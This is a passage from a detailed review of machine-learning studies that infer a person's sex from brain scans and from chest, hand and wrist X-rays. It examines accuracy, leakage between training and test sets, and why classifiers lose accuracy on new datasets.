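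The 88% also seems to conflict with Leming and Suckling's finding that task scans are less informative than resting ones, but they used correlations from a single task, whereas this result combines activation from seven. Results for single tasks here ranged from 61% to 79%, so the choice of task makes a large difference.

The team then gave each person a sex-typicality score for every type of input, equal to the probability that the classifier assigned to the person's recorded sex. The correlations between scores for task-specific activation, adjusted regional volume and behaviour were all weaker than 0.07. They should have been stronger if brains varied along a single scale from male to female, because people with typical activation would also have typical volumes and behaviour.

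Random error in the scores pulls such correlations towards zero, but it can't easily explain values this low. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.07, √(a × b) would have to be 0.14, so at least one of the scores would have to be almost pure noise. Random error could therefore be hiding a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

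If the activation classifier had relied mainly on brain size, women with large brains should have had less typical scores for both activation and raw volume, so the two scores should have been correlated. The team describes the correlations across all its activation, volume and behaviour scores, including those based on raw volumes, as weak.

Fewer than 7% of women and 2% of men got the right label from all 16 classifiers in the study. These low percentages follow largely from the classifiers' error rates and the weak correlations between their scores. If 16 classifiers were independent and each was 75% accurate, all of them would be right for only about 1% of people (0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.01).

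To compare men and women directly, the team mapped how activation across the cortex related to each of 57 behavioural measures in each of the seven tasks. Of the 399 pairs of maps, 29 differed between the sexes at p < 0.05, where about 20 would by chance. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Men and women differed in average activation, but the link between activation and behaviour was broadly the same. This makes a large sex difference in brain–behaviour relationships less likely, but it doesn't refute the Stanford claim, which concerned resting scans and features chosen because they separated the sexes.

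### Children and adolescents

Unlike the studies of adults, the study by Keller and colleagues used a map of each child's own functional networks as input. These networks occupy slightly different patches of cortex in different people, so with a fixed map of regions, a difference in position can be mistaken for a difference in connectivity. The team used two resting scans and three task scans to estimate how strongly each of 59,412 points on the cortex belonged to each of 17 networks, which gave about a million numbers per child.

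Keller's team used data from 6,437 children aged 9 and 10 in the ABCD study, scanned at 21 sites. They divided the children into two matched samples. Within each, they trained a linear support vector machine on half of the children and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Average accuracy was 87.4% in the first sample and 87.2% in the second. The same method had reached 82.9% in an earlier study of 693 people aged 8 to 23. The team suggests that the larger sample and narrower age range explain the improvement.

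The second sample confirms that the method works on new children, but it is not an external test, because the team trained new classifiers on it. Training a classifier at some sites and testing it at the others would have been a harder test. Before training, the team regressed out age, site and head movement, but not head size, so head size may have contributed to the accuracy. Strict limits on movement also made the sample less typical. Only 7,459 of the study's 11,878 children had complete scans with little enough movement to use, and the team then excluded siblings.

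Puberty is less likely to explain the sex differences here than in the anatomical study of 12- to 21-year-olds. Keller's team found no significant association between the network maps and pubertal stage, pubertal timing or hormone levels in saliva, and the sex differences remained after the team adjusted for these measures. But many of the girls had already entered puberty, so the study can't show whether the differences existed beforehand.

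The classification relied most on the frontoparietal, ventral attention and default mode networks, which support functions such as planning, attention and thought about oneself. It relied less on networks for vision and movement. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in 3,355 people aged 5 to 23 from four independent datasets. The study compared group averages and did not train a classifier to infer sex. Females had stronger connectivity within networks, most clearly within the default mode network, while males had stronger connectivity between networks. In females, regions that handle sensation and movement were also more separate from regions that handle abstract thought.

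The agreement across four datasets is good evidence that these average differences do not depend on a single scanner or group of children. But it is of little use for predicting how well a classifier would transfer between the datasets, because a small average difference can appear in all of them and still be too weak to identify an individual's sex.

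## Sex from chest, hand and wrist X-rays

Chest X-rays are easier to classify by sex than brain scans are, because some of the differences are visible to the naked eye and hospitals take enough of these images to train a network on tens of thousands. Two radiologists who tried to infer sex from hand X-rays did little better than guess, while a network was right about 96% of the time.

### Cues in a chest X-ray

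On a chest X-ray, breast tissue absorbs part of the beam and leaves a pale shadow over the lower lungs. Men tend to have a larger rib cage, heavier bones and a bigger heart. Mineral deposits in the rib cartilage are a finer clue. Forensic examiners use them to estimate age and sex, according to *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021).

Radiologists can use at least some of these cues. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three chest radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to infer sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The team took the images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and balanced them on all three attributes. The radiologists did relatively well on sex, much worse on age and only slightly better than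 chance on race.

Studies using heat maps differ on which areas networks rely on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained a network on patients with respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, and its maps highlighted the breasts and shoulder blades. Yang, Pan and colleagues report the breast shadow and the lower neck, though their paper does not print the map. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning prediction of sex on chest radiographs*, found similar maps across four network designs and two datasets, with highlights on the upper ribs, the lower chest around the diaphragm, and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). The lower chest highlight may reflect the breasts, since their shadow falls there when a patient stands.

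As with the brain, a network may not need the areas that appear bright on a heat map. Blanking out the breasts and measuring accuracy again would test more directly whether the network needs them. Researchers have cropped the breasts out of chest X-rays to find out whether breasts cause diagnostic errors, but that experiment does not measure how well a network can still infer sex.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) includes a test of a convolutional network that edits chest X-rays to remove signs of the patient's sex. A separate classifier could still infer sex from the edited images, with an AUC of about 1.00 however strong the editing was. Sex may be visible in too many places for a modest edit to hide, or this network may have changed the images too little.

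### Internal and external results

The table lists AUCs for networks trained to infer sex from chest X-rays. "NIH" refers to ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, and CheXpert is a dataset from Stanford.

| Study | Dataset | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | NIH, 112,120 images | 1.0 | 662 images from China | 0.98 |
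| Li and colleagues | NIH, 97,560 images | 0.98–0.99 | CheXpert | 0.95 (best of four designs) |
| Li and colleagues | CheXpert, 97,560 images | 0.98–0.99 | NIH | 0.94 (best of four designs) |
| Adleberg and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR, 55,174 images | 0.999 | CheXpert, 29,452 images | 0.994 |
| Adleberg and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR, 55,174 images | 0.999 | New York hospitals, 100 images | 0.997 |
| Yang, Pan and colleagues | One hospital in Taiwan, 66,643 images | 0.99999 | None | – |
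| Jabbour and colleagues | One hospital in Michigan, 1,296 patients | 0.96 | None | – |

Yi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology “forensics”*, took a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs and trained it further on 70% of the NIH images. Its AUC in internal testing rounds to 1.0. AuntMinnie's *Deep learning tool plumbs x rays for patient gender age* reports an accuracy of 98%. The AUC was about 0.02 lower on the Chinese images, which came from both adults and children.

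To compare the datasets fairly, Li's team cut both to the same size, with equal numbers of men's and women's images. It then trained four network designs (Inception-V3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) on each dataset, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Can Predict Sex on Chest X-ray*. It tested each network externally on the other dataset. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 corresponds to an error rate of 5–7% at the best cutoff, and an AUC of 0.94 to 0.95 to one of 12–14%, so errors roughly doubled on the external test even for the designs that transferred best.

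Jason Adleberg's team in New York lost far less. Ridley, in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*, gives the sizes of its external tests. The New York test had only 100 images for this task, so its AUC of 0.997 is imprecise. With 50 men and 50 women, a single man whose image scored above every woman's would lower the AUC by 0.02. The CheXpert result is much firmer, because it rests on 20,573 patients. (The team's label was self-reported gender, which matches recorded sex for nearly everyone.)

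Both teams tested networks on CheXpert, but Li's best result there was 0.95 and Adleberg's was 0.994. The choice of images probably explains much of the gap. Adleberg's team trained only on posteroanterior images, in which the beam travels from back to front, usually through a standing patient. Staff often X-ray very sick patients from the front, in bed, with a portable machine. Such images make up 60.5% of the frontal views in MIMIC-CXR (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*). These images are harder to read because tubes and wires cover parts of the chest and the breasts spread sideways when a patient lies down. Adleberg's test images amount to about 15% of CheXpert's frontal views, so the team probably selected posteroanterior images there too.

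CheXpert also contains side views, about one image in seven, whereas the NIH collection has none. If Li's team left them in, its NIH-trained networks had to classify a view they had not been trained on. That could not explain the whole drop in performance, since performance fell about as much when the CheXpert-trained networks were tested on NIH images.

Yang, Pan and colleagues had the easiest images, because they used X-rays from health screening at a single hospital and excluded everyone with signs of lung disease, injury, surgery or an implant. The internal AUC was 0.9999943. The 6,664 people in the test set form about 11 million pairs of one man and one woman, and the network put only about 60 of these pairs in the wrong order. This leaves almost no room for errors in the records. If the hospital had recorded one man as a woman, the network would probably have scored him as more male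 than about half of the other men, and the AUC would have fallen to about 0.9999. The result shows how clear the difference between the sexes is in healthy adults at one hospital, but the team advises retraining the network on local images before using it elsewhere.

### Images and patients

The NIH figures in Yi's abstract, "48,780 females" and 63,340 males, are counts of images rather than patients. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* reports that the collection contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. Li's figure of 97,560 is exactly twice the number of women's images in the NIH collection, so the team balanced the sexes by image rather than by patient.

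This matters for the internal tests. Li's team split each dataset at random into training, validation and test images, in a ratio of 70:10:20, and Yi's team used the same proportions. Neither abstract mentions keeping a patient's images together. Suppose that a split ignores patients, and that the patient in a test image has three other images in the collection. The chance that at least one of these is in the training set is:

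1 − 0.3³ = 97%

If the same person's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets, a network could score well partly by recognising patients. Yang, Pan and colleagues avoided this by assigning everyone with repeated X-rays to the training set, which left one image per person for testing.

Recognition of patients from training is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy. The Taiwanese network was nearly perfect without it, and Yi's network did well on Chinese patients who could not have been in its training data. Overlap between training and test patients may still have inflated the internal scores slightly, which would explain part of the drop from Li's internal results to the external ones.

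### Why children are harder to classify

A network that Yi's team trained and tested only on children's X-rays had an AUC of 0.91. AuntMinnie reported its accuracy as 83%, which means it misclassified about one child in six, compared with one patient in 50 for the full dataset.

Sex is harder to infer from a chest X-ray before puberty because girls have no breast shadow and the sexes differ much less in chest size and bone thickness than they do later. Age also causes far more variation among children than sex does. A 3-year-old boy's chest looks more like a 3-year-old girl's than a 16-year-old boy's, so a network has to detect the sex difference despite the much larger effect of growth.

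The children's network was also trained on far fewer images, about 3,800 (70% of the roughly 5,400 in the NIH collection from patients up to the age of 18), compared with about 78,000 for the main network. Less training data lowers accuracy by itself, as it did in Ebel's experiments with brain scans. But Jabbour's team reached an AUC of 0.96 with a cohort of only 1,296 adults, many of them gravely ill, so lack of data is probably not the whole explanation. Training a network on 3,800 images of adults from the same collection would help show how much of the gap is due to anatomy.

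The score of 0.91 combines results for toddlers and for teenagers who have finished puberty, so it doesn't show how accuracy varies with age. If breast tissue is the main cue, accuracy should be close to the adult level among the oldest children and much lower among the youngest.

### Hands and wrists

For hands, the pattern across ages seems to differ. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays of left hands and wrists from Massachusetts General Hospital. The patients were 5 to 70 years old, with a median age of 12. About four in five images came from an earlier project on children's skeletal development, and the rest were adults' X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal.

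Software first isolated the hand in each X-ray, which removed written markers that might have revealed the person's sex. It then increased the contrast and passed a 512 × 512 pixel image to the network. Of 10,318 images, the team used 7,251 for training, 1,536 for choosing the best version of the network and 1,531 for testing. The network classified 95.9% of the test images correctly, with a kappa of 0.92, and did equally well on both sexes.

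Accuracy did not differ significantly between age groups, but a moderate drop at some ages could have gone unnoticed. The team divided the test images into 19 groups averaging about 80 images each, and accuracy in a group of that size has a margin of error of more than four percentage points. A fall to the 83% that Yi's team found for children's chest X-rays would probably have shown up, at least if it had affected most of the childhood groups.

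The paper does not describe any step to keep all of a patient's images in the same set. Doctors often X-ray a child's hand repeatedly to follow growth, so some children may have had images in both the training and test sets.

### What two readers can establish

Yune's team gave 50 of the test images to two radiologists, one with 15 years' experience and the other in the third year of specialist training. They got 58% and 46% right, with kappas of 0.15 and −0.08, and agreed with each other on only 52% of the images.

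The team then tried to teach both readers using other X-rays labelled with the patient's sex and overlaid with the network's heat maps. The experienced radiologist studied 70 and the trainee studied 120, but neither found a pattern that distinguished the sexes. On a second attempt at the same 50 images, the experienced radiologist again scored 58% and the trainee fell to 42%. The trainee gave the same answer both times for 76% of the images, which suggests that the trainee was following a rule unrelated to sex.

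The test images were all ones that the network had classified correctly with 100% confidence, so its accuracy on them is necessarily 100%. The 95.9% comes from a broader set. The selection probably did not put the radiologists at a disadvantage, because the clearest images for a network may also be the clearest for a person. But because the test included none of the network's mistakes, it is impossible to tell whether the radiologists could have corrected any, as the neurologist in Ebel's study occasionally did.

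With 50 images, a score of 58% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 71%, and a score of 46% is compatible with about 33% to 60%. The experiment therefore rules out an accuracy near the network's for these two people, but not a modest ability in the more experienced one. It is also weak evidence about people who have practised. Radiologists normally know the patient's sex before they look at a hand, so they have no reason to learn to infer it, and 70 or 120 examples is little training compared with the 7,251 that the network received.

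People can infer an adult's sex from a hand X-ray by measuring the bones rather than just looking at them. Yune and colleagues cite a 2014 study of adults in Western Australia by DeSilva, Flavel and Franklin, in which a formula based on eight measurements of hand and wrist bones reached 91% accuracy. The network's advantage over this method is that it needs no measurements and also works on children.

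### Bone maturity as a cue

The two radiologists marked the brightest places on the heat maps of 25 female and 25 male hands. Each could mark a given place once per image, so a place could be marked at most 50 times for each sex.

| Patients | Place | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Joint between the wrist and the index finger's hand bone | 30 |
| Female | Joint between the wrist and the middle finger's hand bone | 24 |
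| Female | Sesamoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb | 18 |
| Male | Joint between the two forearm bones at the wrist | 31 |
| Male | Growth plate and end of the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side | 13 |
| Male | Knuckle of the middle finger | 9 |

Some of these places change visibly as a child matures. A child's bones have growth plates, layers of cartilage near their ends that gradually turn into bone. Girls go through these changes earlier than boys, by around two years at puberty. The sesamoid becomes visible on X-rays around puberty, and the growth plate of the radius closes several years later. Both happen sooner in girls.

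The network received only the picture, not the child's age. Combined with age, maturity would be a strong clue, because a 13-year-old whose growth plates have almost closed is probably a girl. But suppose girls reach every stage exactly two years before boys, and a dataset has equal numbers of girls and boys of every age. A hand at a given stage could then just as easily belong to a girl of 11 as to a boy of 13, so maturity alone would carry almost no information about sex.

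Skeletal maturity can still help when combined with bone proportions. Boys reach the same stage of maturity two years later than girls, so they have had more time to grow, and their bones may be longer or thicker relative to one another. A network could judge the stage from the growth plates and then check whether the proportions fit a girl or a boy at that stage.

Maturity could also become a clue because of how doctors choose patients. Yune's team notes that many children have these X-rays because of early puberty, absent puberty or short stature. If a hospital sees more girls for early puberty and more boys for delayed growth, the mix of ages at each stage of maturity will differ between the sexes, and a network can use that difference. This cue would disappear at a hospital with different referral habits.

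None of this works for adults, whose growth plates have closed. The network was about as accurate for them as for children, so it must also have learned differences in the shape or proportions of mature bones. It had little direct information about size, the best-known difference between men's and women's hands, because the software rescaled every picture to the same dimensions.

### Patients with atypical development

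Yune's team excluded patients with certain diagnoses from the main dataset and tested the network on 44 of them separately. These were 17 people with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that alters sex hormone levels, 16 with other conditions that affect sexual development, such as Turner and Klinefelter syndromes, and 11 transgender people. Yune's team reported an accuracy of 77.8%, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 34 of 44, or 77.3%.

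Even with so few patients, this is clearly below 95.9%, since the plausible range is about 63% to 87%. The team suggests that altered hormones or chromosomes may have changed how these patients' bones developed. It also warns of possible selection bias, because the patients all had a medical reason for a hospital X-ray and a particular diagnosis code in their records.

The team counted the network's answer for a transgender patient as correct if it matched the sex assigned at birth, and 9 of 11 answers did. With so few patients, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%, so the result does not establish that the network is less accurate for transgender people than for others.

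### Forensic work on hands

Yune's team did not test its network on images from another hospital, or on right hands. Later work supports the general finding but is not an external test of that network. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, published in 2026, describes a system that first locates landmarks in an X-ray of a child's hand and wrist and then estimates age and sex together. The system was 94% accurate for sex, and its age estimates were off by 7.75 months on average.

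The paper compares this 94% with results from parts of the skeleton where the sexes differ more. It cites an accuracy of over 95% for the pelvis, though its table lists the source, Bewes and colleagues (2019), under the skull. Either way, a network appears to infer sex from a child's hand almost as accurately as from those bones. This might help an examiner a lot when only a hand is available, though it would add little when the whole skeleton is.

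The benefit depends on accuracy in the population that the remains came from. For chests, the tests in China and across American hospitals give examiners some idea of how much accuracy is likely to drop in a new population. For hands, two separately trained networks reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the differences between the sexes are real. Accuracy could still fall a lot when a network is used on a different group of children, especially if it relied partly on referral patterns.

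### Models that nobody trained to infer sex

All the networks above learned from images labelled with sex. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on a broad collection of images. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that summarise it, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers for each task.

To test whether an embedding contains information about a patient's sex, researchers leave the large model unchanged and train a probe, usually a logistic regression, to infer sex from the embedding. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also uses a small neural network and a method that copies the label of the most similar images, and it keeps all of a patient's images in the same data split. The table shows results for linear probes.

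| Model | Original training material | Test collection | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero | Chest X-rays and written reports | MIMIC-CXR | 0.92 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | CheXpert | 0.89 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | NIH | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | General images | CheXpert | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | CheXpert | 1.00 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | NIH | 1.00 |

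The CheXzero figure comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues, who used the same 480 images as their test of radiologists. The model outperformed the radiologists at predicting sex, though by less than at predicting age. The other figures come from Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, who used 15,000 patients from each collection. They averaged the embeddings of each patient's images, which removes some noise, so their task was easier than classifying a single X-ray. They treat RAD-DINO's result on CheXpert as an upper bound because the model's original training data included CheXpert images.

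CheXzero was trained to match X-rays with reports, which may mention the patient's sex, and this could explain how it came to separate the sexes without sex labels. Reports can't be the general explanation, because DINOv2 was trained on general images without any text, and its embeddings still contained enough information to predict sex with an AUC of 0.98.

Kim and colleagues confirmed the finding on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR, with each patient's images kept together. They probed six models, four of which had never been trained on medical images. Sex was the most strongly encoded of 24 patient characteristics, with a mean AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.83 for race and 0.774 for heart failure.

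A chest X-ray contains obvious information about sex, so any embedding that preserves the main features of the image will preserve some of it. The probe is trained with labels and learns which of the embedding's numbers to use. A high AUC means the embedding contains information about sex, but a diagnostic classifier built on the same numbers may or may not use it. In Kim's experiments, removing the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from sex changed the AUC for detecting chest abnormalities by less than 0.001.

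That removal was incomplete, since a small neural network could still infer sex from the adjusted embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, higher than the linear probes' AUC before the adjustment. Kim's team concludes that the embeddings still encoded sex nonlinearly. The adjustment itself may also have leaked some information about sex into the embeddings, as in Hamdan's experiments, and a test with shuffled embeddings could help check this.

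Models that answer in words do much worse, at least with hands. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 evaluation of general-purpose models that accept both images and text, found that most were close to chance at inferring sex from hand X-rays. Their age estimates were off by more than ten years on average. The paper takes this as a sign that the models do not rely on sex or age when they look for fractures. But a model's answer can leave out information that its internal numbers contain. Yang, Liu and colleagues got a lower AUC from CheXzero when they tested it with sentences such as "The patient's gender is female" instead of a probe. Probing the language models' image embeddings would better test whether they encode sex.

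## Why accuracy falls on new datasets

Classifiers usually make more errors on images from other datasets than on held-back images from their own, but the loss of accuracy varies widely. A logistic regression trained on brain scans from north-east Germany was still 92% accurate on scans of young Americans. Three neural networks trained on scans from London hospitals correctly classified only half the scans from a study of ageing, which is no better than guessing. The general cause is dataset shift, meaning any difference in people, scanners or processing between the training data and the new data.

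Dataset shift sometimes only leaves the cutoff in the wrong place, but it can also make men's and women's scores overlap more, which changing the cutoff cannot fix.

### A cutoff that no longer fits

The rule that Ebel and colleagues derived from the SHIP data labels everyone with a total intracranial volume (TIV) below 1,530 ml as female. In their sample from the Human Connectome Project, the mean TIV was 1,584 ml for men and 1,367 ml for women, which is 25 ml and 39 ml lower than in SHIP. Suppose that the standard deviation within each sex is 114 ml, as the figures from Sanchis-Segura and colleagues imply for the same project. The German rule then gives:

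women labelled correctly = Φ((1,530 − 1,367) / 114) = Φ(1.43) = 92%

men labelled correctly = Φ((1,584 − 1,530) / 114) = Φ(0.47) = 68%

The rule's accuracy on the Americans, averaged over the two sexes, is 80%. The best cutoff for them, halfway between their two means, would get 83% of each sex right. The average is only three points lower with the original cutoff, but the errors are uneven, with nearly a third of the men mislabeled and only one woman in 13. The AUC is 0.91 with either cutoff. By the same arithmetic, the rule was already less accurate for men in SHIP, where it would get about 86% of women and 76% of men right.

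Scans from 50 men and 50 women at the new site would be enough to fix this. The estimated midpoint would usually be within 22 ml of the true one, and an error of that size lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Neural networks can fail in the same way. Sharifian, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification*, trained three 3D networks on IXI, a collection of about 600 scans of healthy people from three London hospitals. They then tested the networks on OASIS3, a study of ageing that includes people with Alzheimer's disease. All three labelled every OASIS3 test scan female.

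The paper's conclusion that the networks had relied entirely on quirks of the London data is too strong for at least one of them. EfficientNet had an AUC of 0.72 on OASIS3, so it still tended to give men and women different scores, but nearly all the scores fell on the same side of the cutoff. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a better cutoff would have raised its accuracy from 50% to about 66%. The other two networks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.28, so a new cutoff would have helped them much less.

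### From Germany to the United States

Ebel's team trained its classifiers on SHIP in three ways and tested each version, without retraining, on the 399 Americans.

| Training scans | Classifier | Accuracy, SHIP | Accuracy, Americans | AUC, SHIP | AUC, Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,298 | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 91.9% | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| All 3,298 | Convolutional network | 91.4% | 85.2% | 0.974 | 0.947 |
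| 1,166 at random | Logistic regression | 92.2% | 87.7% | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| 1,166 at random | Convolutional network | 87.3% | 80.5% | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| 1,166 matched for TIV | Logistic regression | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.978 | 0.940 |
| 1,166 matched for TIV | Convolutional network | 88.1% | 76.4% | 0.949 | 0.881 |

A misplaced cutoff explains little of the drop in accuracy. For the logistic regression trained on matched people, the best cutoff for the Americans was close to the original one, but men's and women's scores were closer together. The scores peaked at about −5 for men and +5 for women in SHIP, and at about −4 and +4 among the Americans, so the gap shrank by 20%. The drop in AUC corresponds to a 23% fall in effect size, so the narrower gap accounts for most of the loss. The patterns the classifier had learned were still present in the Americans, but they were weaker.

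Age may explain part of the fall in accuracy, since the Germans averaged 53 years and the Americans 29. Gray matter filled 42% of the average skull in SHIP and 49% in the American sample, probably because of ageing, though the scanners may have contributed. Rescaling each image removes the overall difference in gray matter, but ageing shrinks some regions more than others, so a classifier trained mostly on older brains may be less accurate on young ones. However, age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SHIP also included people in their twenties, and the classifier trained on matched people was accurate for them too.

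The classifiers trained on matched people lost the most accuracy, 8 points for logistic regression and 12 for the network, compared with 4 and 7 for the versions trained on an equal number of random people. This is probably because the team matched the Germans for TIV but not the Americans. A classifier trained on random people can use whatever information about head size remains after processing, and this also helps on the American data because American men have larger heads too. Matching removed that information and even left the classifiers with a slight tendency to classify larger heads as female, which lowers accuracy in an ordinary population.

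The same mismatch lowered the accuracy of Wiersch's classifier by about six points within the same study. Much of the fall from 92.7% to 84.7% in Ebel's study may therefore have come from testing on unmatched people, and only part of it from the move to another country and scanner. A test on Americans matched for total intracranial volume would separate the two effects.

### Four cities

Populations also differ in ancestry and upbringing. In *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on gray matter volumes from 1,244 young adults in Boston and tested them on people of the same age range in Beijing, Tel Aviv and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They used support vector machines and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and gave each type the data in six forms, for 12 versions in all.

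The simplest form was the z-score, which is how many standard deviations each volume lies above or below the average for the person's own city. The table gives the results for a support vector machine with z-scores, then for all 12 versions.

| Test city | Trained in Boston, z-scores | Trained locally, z-scores | Trained in Boston, range of 12 | Trained in Boston, average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
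| Cambridge | 86% | 66% | 71–86% | 77% |
| Beijing | 75% | 73% | 59–75% | 67% |
| Tel Aviv | 71% | 53% | 56–72% | 64% |

Ebel and colleagues cite this study for accuracies between 71% and 86% in other regions. Those figures cover only the z-score results, and the full range starts at 56%. In neighboring Boston, the 12 versions averaged about 73%, so accuracy didn't fall there. The results give little support to ancestry as the main cause of the losses elsewhere, because the classifiers did slightly better in Beijing than in Tel Aviv. Each city also had its own scanner and volunteers, so the study can't establish the main cause.

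With z-scores, the imported classifier, trained on Boston scans, beat the local one in all three cities, and it did better in 19 of the 36 comparisons overall. Boston's training set was large, and in these tests its size often outweighed the disadvantage of using scans from elsewhere. A hospital deciding whether to use an imported classifier should therefore compare it with one it could train on its own scans, because the imported classifier's accuracy where it was trained is irrelevant to that choice.

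Joel's team concludes, more sceptically, that a brain which counts as typically male in one place may count as typically female in another. The team bases this on how often the imported and local classifiers agreed about the same person. In Beijing, for example, the two were 75% and 73% accurate with z-scores and agreed on 71% of people. They would have agreed on 61% if their errors had been unrelated, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team could be right, but two classifiers that had learned the same real difference would also disagree often if either had learned it imprecisely. The local classifier in Tel Aviv was only 53% accurate, so its disagreements with the imported one are weak evidence about brains there.

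### Scanners and processing

Scanners leave traces in their images that standard processing doesn't remove. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* describes networks trained to identify a scanner's manufacturer (GE, Philips or Siemens) from brain images. The researchers had already removed the skull from each image, evened out the brightness, aligned the brain with a template and put the intensities on a common scale. The networks still identified the manufacturer correctly more than 98% of the time in three datasets and 93% to 96% of the time in a fourth.

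Measurements taken from the images also vary between scanners. The same paper cites a difference of 0.15 mm in measured cortical thickness between GE and Siemens scanners, which is large given that the cortex is only about 2.5 mm thick on average.

How much harm a new scanner does depends on the kind of change. If it adds an amount cⱼ to voxel j in everyone's scan, a logistic regression's score moves by

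Σ wⱼcⱼ

for every person alike, which a new cutoff can correct. A scanner that blurs fine detail does more damage, because it weakens the patterns themselves and brings the scores of men and women closer together.

Sanchis-Segura and colleagues measured the effect of processing alone, which is rarely done. They tested their 12 classifiers, trained on American data, on 342 young adults from their own Spanish sample. Every row of the table covers the same people and scanners, and the rows differ only in how head size was treated.

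| Input | Held-back Americans | Spanish sample | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIV alone | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Raw regional volumes | 82% | 74% | 8 |
| Volumes scaled to a common head size | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Volumes divided by TIV | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Power-corrected volumes | about 60% | about 58% | 1 |
| Residuals | about 60% | about 58% | 3 |

Total intracranial volume (TIV) alone transferred better than 116 regional volumes. Some of TIV's 4-point loss in accuracy could be chance, given the size of the two test groups. One classifier, which was only 55% accurate on the raw volumes, lowered the average for the regional volumes, but most of the others also did slightly worse than TIV alone.

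Dividing or scaling the volumes made accuracy fall much more on new datasets. A likely reason is that a volume divided by total intracranial volume (TIV) reflects how much of the skull the gray matter fills, and this share depends on age, the scanner and where the software draws the boundary between tissues. A classifier tuned to small differences in that share can easily make errors when the share is higher or lower across a whole new population.

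Accuracy fell little with the power-corrected volumes and residuals because it was already low. The sex differences in these measures were nevertheless the most consistent. Effect sizes in the American data fell within the range predicted from an earlier analysis of the Spanish sample for 95% of regions after power correction and 91% with residuals, but for only 45% with raw volumes. A sex difference can therefore be stable across populations and still be too small to classify individuals.

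### Where the near-chance figures come from

Some critics of this research give the impression that sex classifiers generally fail outside their own dataset. In *You don't 'think like' a man or woman*, Eliot (2021) writes that the algorithms "don't translate across populations, such as European versus Chinese." According to the academic review that her article summarises, as quoted by Ebel and colleagues, only two studies had tested their algorithms on external populations, and accuracy in both "dropped to near chance levels".

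Eliot's article links to the study by Joel and colleagues in the same passage, so it is the obvious source for the Chinese comparison. But the study's Boston classifiers were 59% to 75% accurate in Beijing. The lower figure is arguably near chance, while the higher one matches their accuracy in Boston. Agreement between the imported and local classifiers, which is a different measure from accuracy, was often close to the level expected by chance. The 58% accuracy that Sanchis-Segura's team got with volumes properly adjusted for head size would also fit the review's description. However, the same classifiers were only about 60% accurate on held-back people from their own dataset, so nearly all of the loss came from the adjustment rather than the change of population.

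Sapuan and colleagues warn that an accuracy of 98% on one dataset might drop to chance on another, but they measured no such drop. The study they cite used functional MRI during a language task, and they report that its accuracy was only 76% to begin with. Accuracy did fall to chance for the networks trained on the London scans, but Ebel's results show that this is not inevitable.

### Cues that exist at only one site

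When a dataset combines scans from several hospitals, a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising the hospital. Suppose that 80% of the people scanned at one hospital have depression and only 20% of those at another. A network that identifies which hospital's scanner produced an image can then be right 80% of the time without detecting anything about depression.

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* measured this effect by splitting the same data in two ways. When scans from every site appeared in both the training and test sets, a classifier for depression in men had a balanced accuracy of 63%. When each site's scans went entirely into one set or the other, it fell to 51%. For women, the figures were 59% and 52%. Chance is 50%, so most of the classifiers' apparent ability to detect depression came from differences between sites.

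The same can happen with sex if some sites scan mostly men and others mostly women. *Neuroharmony*, a paper on correcting for scanner differences, mentions scanners dominated by one sex in a collection of scans for autism research. But this can't explain high accuracy in a dataset from a single scanner, because a signature that is the same in everyone's scan can't distinguish men from women.

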